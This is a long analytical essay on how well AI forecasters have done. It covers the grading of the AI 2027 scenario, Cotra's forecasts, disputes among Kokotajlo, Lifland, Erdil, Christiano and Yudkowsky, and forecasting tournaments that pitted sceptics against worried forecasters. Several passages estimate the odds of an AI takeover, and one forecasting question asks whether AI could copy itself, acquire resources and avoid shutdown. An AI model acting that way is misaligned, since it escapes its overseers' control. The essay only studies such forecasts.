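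AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that, since the respondents were about right on benchmarks, one could "naively" conclude that high-level machine intelligence is on track for 2030. But the same reasoning would support later dates too, because the people who gave those dates were just as accurate. If a year's scores fit both views equally well, they shouldn't change the odds between them. Epoch AI's analysis suggests this may happen because people can expect the same benchmark scores next year but disagree about how much those scores reveal about the distance to human-level AI.

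The three AI Futures Project staff who agreed to share their names did better than most respondents. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was 8th among the 138 who had answered before o3. Compared with other respondents, all three did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast AI progressed in 2025 compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and a pace of 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but by AI Futures Project's count it reached 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, which is a pace of about 0.2 if we assume a straight line.

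Overall, the authors estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. Seven of their fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted, so they averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually would have given their scenario a higher score, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

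Commercial predictions were comparatively accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, though its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of the predicted June. The score for time horizons depends on which forecast is graded. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error.

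The grade for uplift in software research is harder to interpret. After publishing the scenario, the authors decided that they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Suppose they had predicted that uplift would rise from 1.3 to 1.5, and it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The increase would match the prediction, but uplift would end at the level where the scenario started. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that the low grade came mostly from this revision to the early 2025 estimate. AI Futures Project told a reader that the scenario was arguably graded "unfairly harshly" as a result.

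The authors judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, but some of these had been easy to get right. They acknowledged that the passage on how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimated the actual lead at zero to two months.

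In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% in their forecasts. We can't attribute the increase to faster progress alone, because they had also dropped the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Those included the SWE-bench prediction, one of the scenario's clearest overestimates. Kokotajlo then moved his forecast for the Automated Coder one month earlier because of the new grade. When forecasters use their own grading as evidence, any leniency in it carries over into their next forecast.

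Outsiders have checked parts of the scenario, with mixed verdicts. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a LessWrong post by wingspan from July, found that agents were progressing more slowly than predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) was more generous, and judged the SWE-bench prediction to be about a month late because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September. It also credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80%, while the scenario's authors graded themselves more strictly and counted 74.5%. The scores probably differ because some allowed a model several attempts at each problem. AI Digest accepted only single attempts, and the best score under that rule was still 80.9% at the end of the year.

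By November 2026 the group thought events had moved faster than the scenario in one respect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, if METR was right that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4%. Even he would then have greatly underestimated the pace of progress, whereas critics expect the group to overestimate it.

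It is too early to count the estimate as one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. The estimate also relies on well-specified tests, and Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest slower progress on real work. Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

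### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Cotra answered AI Digest's survey on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, and finished third overall. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and somewhat too high on public concern. She predicted $17 billion in revenue, which was far too low. She points out that her errors on benchmarks and revenue are the reverse of the usual complaint that forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

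She then began to err in the other direction on software, underestimating progress. In January 2026, when METR's longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her software forecasts "much too conservative".

Cotra had also listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how they stood on 13 August. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, completing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably produce a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video.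 Of the harder tasks, Cotra thought AI had managed one "in spirit", publishing a paper in a top mathematics journal, though people told her that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but a simple count of completed tasks gives a smaller lead. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. About 60% of the forecast period had passed, so AI would have completed three at an even pace, and she could count three or four. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

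We can learn little from this about her more extreme forecasts. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and 5% that it would outperform the best human experts in every domain. If neither happens, we will have little more basis for choosing between her forecasts and those of someone who had said 1%, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave about rare events.

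### The forecasts for 2026 so far

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It doesn't appear to have published the combined forecasts, but some individual predictions already allow a provisional comparison.

Revenue is again ahead of Cotra's forecast. Her median for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together was $110 billion a year by December, and Todd reports that the first two alone had reached $100 billion by July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then grew even faster, more than tripling in the first quarter of 2026. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would reach $55 billion by the end of 2026, and at least one company had reached about $60 billion by mid-year.

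That $60 billion comes from *How did Leopold do?*, a review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The essay predicted $100 billion by mid-2026, and the review calls revenue his clearest miss. So people who expect rapid progress have made revenue forecasts that were too low, slightly too low and much too high.

*AI 2027* looks less accurate on time horizons. According to its authors, a central version of their 2025 model implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Reaching that from METR's May estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes would take more than five doublings, or one every six to seven weeks. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of the year. METR's new and longer tasks could change these estimates, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

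### Longer-range forecasts

If progress runs at 75% of the speed a scenario predicts, a milestone forecast for two years out will arrive eight months late, and one forecast for ten years out will arrive more than three years late. A small error over one year can therefore grow into a large one by 2035, even if the forecast has no other errors.

Few members of the community have a forecasting record longer than a year or two. The best known is Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described what he expected AI to look like each year until 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls his forecasts remarkably accurate, though its author helped write *AI 2027*. It also lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and he expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

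This is better evidence about long-range skill than any one-year survey, but selection affects it too, because people remember the forecast for having done well. If fifty people had written similar posts in 2021, and each had a 5% chance of being largely right by luck, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them looked prescient today. The forecasts in *AI 2027* are more informative in this respect because many people were paying attention to them before anyone knew the outcome.

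*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Aschenbrenner's main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was about competition between developers and had little to do with how quickly AI would improve.

Public concern is the clearest case in these records of forecasters erring in the same direction. The survey's median was about three times too high, Cotra's forecast was also too high, and the *AI 2027* team calls public attention to AI "our biggest predictive error". The team suspects it chose a poor measure, since AI seems to them far more prominent than a year earlier. But people who think about AI every day could easily overestimate how soon it will worry everyone else. Even here the errors weren't uniform, because AI Futures Project's named staff did better on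 this question in the survey than most respondents.

### Who chose the questions

People who expect fast progress wrote most of the questions used to score them. Lifland, who co-founded AI Digest and co-wrote *AI 2027*, decided how to resolve and score the 2025 survey, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard. About half the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, because the organisers think automating this research could lead to a surge in AI's abilities. They asked nothing about robots, wages or productivity.

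This choice limits what the results can show. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 96% forecast about graduate exams but not the conclusion it was meant to support. They could have given the same benchmark forecasts as the survey's respondents and still disagreed with them about the next ten years. If the community expects too much from AI outside coding and mathematics, a survey made up largely of coding and mathematics questions won't reveal it.

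The organisers' judgement can also affect the record after respondents have answered. In its interim report, AI Digest expected to leave the question about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons unresolved, because OpenAI had replaced the rating system the question relied on. In the final results, AI Digest counted it as a "yes". This may well be the right decision, since Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2 met the old standard, but it added to the record a question on which respondents had underestimated AI.

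## Disagreement inside the community

People who work on AI risk have argued with one another in public for years. Their forecast dates have differed by decades, and some have given risk estimates ten times as high as others. These disagreements are the best evidence against the claim that they all think alike. Four of their disputes show what they disagree about and how much they all still assume.

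### Yudkowsky against Open Philanthropy

By December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in a forum post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, that effective altruists generally, and their main funder, Open Philanthropy, had expected AGI too late and thought it too safe. His main examples were Cotra's 2020 report, whose median forecast was about 30 years away, and a report in which her colleague Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%.

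Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of several steps that would all have to happen. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", because a writer who underestimates the probability of every step gets a final estimate that is far too low. For example, if six steps each have a 90% chance, the chance of all six is 53%, but a writer who gives each step 60% would estimate 5%.

Yudkowsky asked insiders for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Friendly discussion of dissenting views would not count. Cremer had similarly thought that tolerating minor dissent reassured members without changing decisions. But she worried that members took extreme predictions too seriously, while he thinks the funder did not take them seriously enough.

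A researcher who had worked at an Open Philanthropy-funded centre agreed that "30 years and 10%" was a fair summary of the organisation's view in 2020, but doubted that this view had much effect on technical grants. Funders can do more about AI that arrives early, so someone with a 30-year median may choose the same projects as someone with a 10-year median. An Open Philanthropy employee had once refused to share an opinion with the researcher, so that grantees would not adopt it. Another reader, who had helped build Davidson's model, said that its basic argument was in place by December 2021. The model pointed to shorter timelines, so people inside the organisation were working on them, although this is less than Yudkowsky had asked for.

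Published forecasts may also misrepresent how much people disagreed. One reader recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy who wanted to take short timelines seriously. They insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

The argument about timelines is about whether comparisons between brains and computers are informative. Critics of the biological anchors report object that engineers and evolution work in completely different ways. The researcher who defended the report replied that similar comparisons had roughly worked for a few other technologies, and that the method, though bad, was better than any other way to forecast timelines.

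Cotra now expects AI much sooner than she did in her report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published on 6 November, she wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. Yudkowsky gave no median of his own in his post, so we can't measure how far apart they still are.

### Sudden or gradual takeoff

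Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed less about when powerful AI would arrive than about how much warning there would be. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, which he defined in 2018 as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. He thought AI slightly weaker than the transformative kind would already be useful, so its economic effects would be obvious. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from modest economic effects to decisive power before any such boom.

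Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this at length in 2021 and struggled to find near-term questions on which their theories predicted different answers. They did disagree on whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it about 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, which is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement, since he had thought it at least twice as likely as Christiano had. Christiano, a member of the community, was also about as surprised as a mixed panel, since domain experts in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament had given 8.6%.

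Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview from November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. The host of Christiano's lectures from the same month, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), reports in the introduction that Christiano considers a takeover "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

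In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. But the timing matters to Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky. At 3% growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and quickly transformed the economy, there would be no time for the economy to double over four years first, so the takeoff would be sudden by Christiano's own test.

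### Erdil's case for longer timelines

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who now works at Google DeepMind, has long given later dates than most people in this community. In 2023 he, Cotra and Kokotajlo each forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. All three answered the same question, so different definitions can't explain the gap.

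In 2025 Erdil argued for timelines of several decades, partly because he thought benchmarks were a poor proxy for the ability to do whole jobs. His median for the full automation of remote work was then 2045. By late November 2026, when he appeared with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median for full automation was 2040.

Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could improve AI research so much that progress would run away even with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate, but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought, including that the gap between their probabilities was not huge. In terms of odds, Kokotajlo's estimate was at least four times Erdil's.

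The next three years may not settle the argument. Erdil gives a probability of 80–90% that no such explosion happens in that time, and Kokotajlo gives less than 50%. If none happens, a reader who began undecided would favour Erdil by roughly two to one, which is far from conclusive. The result would be even weaker evidence if governments or companies deliberately slowed development, because Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that they won't. Their predictions for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

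### Kokotajlo against Lifland

Colleagues who use the same model can disagree too. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. They choose somewhat different inputs and trust the model to different degrees. In their August update, Kokotajlo mostly accepted its output, while Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered flaws and possible data shortages. He had made the same kind of adjustment to their 2025 model and later thought he had been right to do so.

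Their best-known work, AI 2027, obscures this disagreement. In Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the scenario's dates roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. His median had moved later by publication, but changing the dates would have taken a lot of work, and the other authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Readers who took 2027 as the team's joint median would have overestimated how much its members agreed and how certain they were.

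By November 2026 most of the gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland had closed. Their forecasts that month concerned a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, and is now 2027. Lifland and colleagues write that they all now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they name METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest reason.

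### Bensinger's survey of risk estimates

Estimates of risk vary even more than dates. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, either because of too little technical safety research or, in a separate question, because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted.

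The median answers were around 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, but individual answers ranged from a few percent or less to above 90%. With answers this far apart, the respondents could hardly have been copying one number. But Bensinger warned that people's opinions may have affected whether they replied, and that many respondents added caveats that the totals leave out. Some of the spread may also come from the wording, since people can disagree about how good the future could have been.

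All 44 respondents had chosen to work on the problem, so even those who gave low estimates presumably thought it deserved serious attention. A survey about risk is also weak evidence about timelines, because someone who gives 5% and someone who gives 90% may expect AGI in the same year and disagree only about whether people will be able to control it.

### How a wide spread can hide a shared error

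Suppose three forecasters give medians of 2028, 2032 and 2045 for AGI. They all assume that current methods will eventually produce AI that can handle messy, open-ended work. If researchers need a breakthrough first, each date should be ten years later.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Third forecaster | Mean | Earliest to latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the assumption holds | 2028 | 2032 | 2045 | 2035 | 17 years |
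| If it fails | 2038 | 2042 | 2055 | 2045 | 17 years |

The forecasters disagree by 17 years whether or not their shared assumption is true, so their disagreement doesn't show whether it is. If the assumption is false, their mean forecast is ten years too early, and averaging removes none of that error.

The same point follows from the variance formula. When two people forecast the same event, the true date cancels out of the difference between their forecasts, which leaves only the difference between their errors. If their errors average zero and have the same variance s² and a correlation of r, then

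average squared difference between two forecasts = 2s²(1 − r).

If two forecasters typically differ by 10 years, each could have a typical error of about 7 years, with no correlation between their errors. A typical error of 20 years and a correlation of 0.875 would explain the difference equally well, but three such forecasters would then be worth only about 1.1 independent ones. We need outcomes to measure the errors and tell which explanation is right.

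Disagreement is more useful when people rely on an assumption to different degrees. For example, three forecasters might predict 2028, 2032 and 2045. If the assumption fails and this adds 15, 10 and 2 years to their forecasts, the dates become 2043, 2042 and 2047. The third forecaster predicted a later date partly because she had never put much weight on the assumption. Including her forecast makes the average less sensitive to the assumption, and asking why she disagrees might expose the problem before the outcome does. Erdil may be in her position on the software-only singularity.

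Cotra's and Davidson's models, both from Open Philanthropy, implied different timelines, but the blogger Scott Alexander writes that both were badly wrong about algorithms, in a passage that a reader quoted under AI Futures Project's grading of its scenario. He writes that the models were close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithmic progress would run at 30% a year when it actually ran at 200%. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and 200% growth multiplies it by 243. Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition task. The error biased both models towards slow progress, whereas critics usually suspect the opposite bias.

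METR's study of Anthropic could cause another shared error. METR attributes about 80% of the company's roughly twofold speed-up to AI. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, and that METR admits readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Cotra all rely on this study, and Cotra thanks both men for comments on her post. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as also a response to it. If METR misjudged the redacted evidence, the forecasts of several people who used to disagree by years could all be too early.

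If METR is right, Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and METR's own team all underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Shared and contested assumptions

The table sets out the main assumptions in these disputes. Some concern dates, and others concern what will happen once AI is powerful.

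| Assumption | Who accepts it | Who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably be able to do nearly all cognitive work by mid-century | Everyone who gives a date | None of them |
| Automating AI research could greatly speed up progress | All, though Erdil thinks a runaway unlikely soon | None of them outright |
| Nobody will deliberately slow development | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Christiano, as a condition of their forecasts | They don't claim it will hold |
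| METR's evidence justifies a high chance of runaway progress within three years | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Erdil |
| Software improvements alone can sustain a runaway | Kokotajlo and Christiano, to a greater degree than Erdil | Erdil |
| Comparisons with the brain help to date AGI | Cotra, in 2020 | Yudkowsky |
| The economy will speed up visibly before AI takes off | Christiano, in 2018 | Yudkowsky |
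| The good behaviour of today's AI is reassuring about future AI | Erdil, more than Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo |

The assumptions in the first two rows are the most likely to cause errors that these disputes would not reveal. If some obstacle kept AI from doing messy work until 2070, Kokotajlo would be more than forty years early and Erdil thirty, so the average of their forecasts would still be far too early. But if software improvements can't sustain a runaway, Kokotajlo's forecast should be thrown off much more than Erdil's, and a reader who knew both forecasts would have had some warning.

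Naam's objection to forecasts based on benchmarks resembles Erdil's, so some members of the community already share it. The objection is compatible with the assumption in the first row, since AI could be worse at real work than its scores imply and still master that work by 2050.

### How outsiders' dates compare

In 2023 the median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil ran from 2027 to 2063. The conference authors' date of 2047 for automating all tasks falls inside that range, but their date of 2116 for automating all occupations is far later. The superforecasters' 13% chance of AGI by 2070 also implies a later median than Erdil's. The definitions differ, and three people chosen for a dialogue because they disagreed can't represent a community. Still, it seems that the community's members disagreed widely about the next forty years but that few of its prominent forecasters held the later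 dates common outside it.

The community's range of forecasts has moved earlier since then, though not everyone has moved to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's study. Earlier in 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism, gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. His range includes most outsiders' dates, but his median is earlier than the conference authors' 2047.

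Adding the superforecasters to the community's average would have made it worse if their late dates came from the same mistake as their low benchmark forecasts. But if those dates reflected real obstacles that people inside the community tend to overlook, the superforecasters would have supplied a kind of disagreement that Kokotajlo, Lifland and even Erdil could not.

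## Experiments that set worried and sceptical forecasters to argue

If superforecasters and people worried about AI disagree because each side has missed facts that the other knows, putting them in contact should bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice, with a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive project in 2023. Both focused more on how dangerous AI is than on when it will arrive. In both, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they started.

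### Four months of the Persuasion Tournament

The AI forecasts for 2025 from the XPT tournament proved too low. The organisers had advertised the tournament on the EA Forum in a post titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022). They promised to team superforecasters with subject-matter experts, and asked applicants about their views on existential risk. Two analysts then sorted applicants by their publications and work history.

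About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an EA meetup, according to a passage from the tournament's report that a reader quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other summaries reverse the numbers. Either way, if everyone answered the question, about a quarter of the 169 participants had been to a meetup.

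Participants first forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in teams that combined the two groups. Finally, they read another team's forecasts and reasoning. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the institute offered rewards for arguments that persuaded other participants, for accuracy on nearer-term questions, and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. The last reward partly compensated for the inability to score forecasts about 2100 yet.

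The table gives each group's median probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. In the last two rows, the experts are AI experts.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
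| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most did not.

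The groups' expectations about AI progress explain only part of the gap. The two groups gave similar forecasts of benchmark scores for 2030, although the experts had assigned higher probabilities to the results AI achieved by 2025. The median superforecaster expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. In a later survey, superforecasters asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 raised their median probability of extinction by AI from 0.38% to 1%, still only a third of the AI experts' figure.

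Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A general view of how fragile the world is could explain that pattern, as could a habit of using larger numbers, but facts about AI can't easily explain it. According to a reader of the announcement, when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their extinction estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants would be less sensitive to the format, but nobody had tested them.

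Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He admits he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten intelligent people could hold this view, and he was unprepared to answer them. On LessWrong he had practised arguing with people who already accepted that AI was advancing fast.

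### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

Some readers attributed the tournament's results to shallow discussion, or to a lack of experts who could argue well for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second experiment that addressed both complaints. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

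The researchers chose eleven sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%, had explained their forecasts well and had cooperated with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the "concerned" group, they wanted eleven people likely to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at organisations such as Epoch AI. Several of the concerned participants had strong forecasting records.

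The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read Karnofsky's essays on AI, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week.

The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse of population or output lasting at least a million years.

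| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range before | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited policymakers' and the public's new attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Only one mentioned a better understanding of a relevant fact, the rate at which other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

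Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group gave the best arguments for the other side, and the lists mostly matched what that side had written. The sceptics' own list and the concerned group's version of it both included the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of separate things that would have to go wrong. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out one concerned participant's argument that survival also requires many things to go right. That argument directly answers the sceptics' point about separate steps, and is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about Carlsmith's report.

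Each side also questioned the other's habits. One sceptic wrote that the concerned group spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Critics make much the same charge against the wider community.

### Where they agreed about 2030

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions whose answers might change someone's estimate of the risk. The groups then forecast the most promising ones. These are some of their median probabilities.

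| By 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 5% |
| One US party's voters are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 10% | 25% |
| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year or more | 2% | 11.5% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
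| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 80% |

On some questions, the sceptics expected more from AI than the concerned group did. Their median on a question about AI coding was 70%, compared with the concerned group's 65%. They also gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems, compared with the concerned group's 10%.

The concerned group gave the higher median on 29 of the 36 questions that resolve by 2030, including questions about reassuring events such as mandatory testing as well as alarming ones such as war. A simple tendency towards pessimism wouldn't produce that pattern. The pattern fits better with a difference that Rosenberg and colleagues observed in the discussions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, a more intelligent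 species, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

### How much the best questions would settle

The question about METR was among those expected to narrow the gap most. In a typical pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the two estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the researchers calculated that learning the answer would reduce this to about 21.5 points on average, a reduction of roughly 5%.

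The researchers also measured how much each person expected to learn from a question. For at least half of the members of each group, the most useful question would provide about 5–10% as much information as knowing whether AI really does cause a catastrophe by 2100. Take someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. Their present estimate is the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their chances:

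0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the answer to this question is worth about 5% as much as learning the final outcome. Measured in percentage points, it is worth 20% as much, because it would move the person's estimate by 7.5 points on average, compared with 37.5 points for the final outcome. The low figures are therefore partly due to small changes counting for little on the logarithmic scale.

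Logic also limits how much convergence anyone can expect. A sceptic who expects new evidence to raise her estimate on average should raise it now. If her estimate is 0.1%, she can therefore see at most a 10% chance that it will later be 1% or more, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. People who disagree this much will rarely find one question whose answer both expect to bring them together.

Learning the answers to several popular questions, such as whether US growth reached 4% a year, would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group.

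Each group expected to learn most by 2030 from whether people like them changed their minds. If the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by AI rose to at least 5% by 2030, the median sceptic would give a 1% chance of catastrophe, against 0.02% if it didn't. The concerned group gave more weight to the views of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano. If at least three of them halved their risk estimates, the group's median estimate would be 6%, against about 32% otherwise. The sceptics' median estimate would be 0.1% either way.

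This might be sensible deference, since Christiano would presumably halve his estimate only if he had learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think that explanation is more likely than social pressure. But deference exposes both the worried and the sceptical forecasters to the mistakes of a few people they respect.

### What failure to converge implies

The mathematician and economist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people who start from the same prior cannot keep disagreeing once their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. People who still disagree after sharing their estimates must therefore have different priors, or at least one of them must be reasoning imperfectly or doubt that the others reason well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cautions that identical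 priors are doubtful in practice.

At the end of the collaboration, the concerned group put the odds of catastrophe at about 1 to 4 and the sceptics at about 1 to 830, a roughly 200-fold difference. Shared evidence would not remove this difference, just as it did not for the two people who started at 10% and 50%. A result ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not would raise the concerned group's estimate from 20% to 71% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 1.2%.

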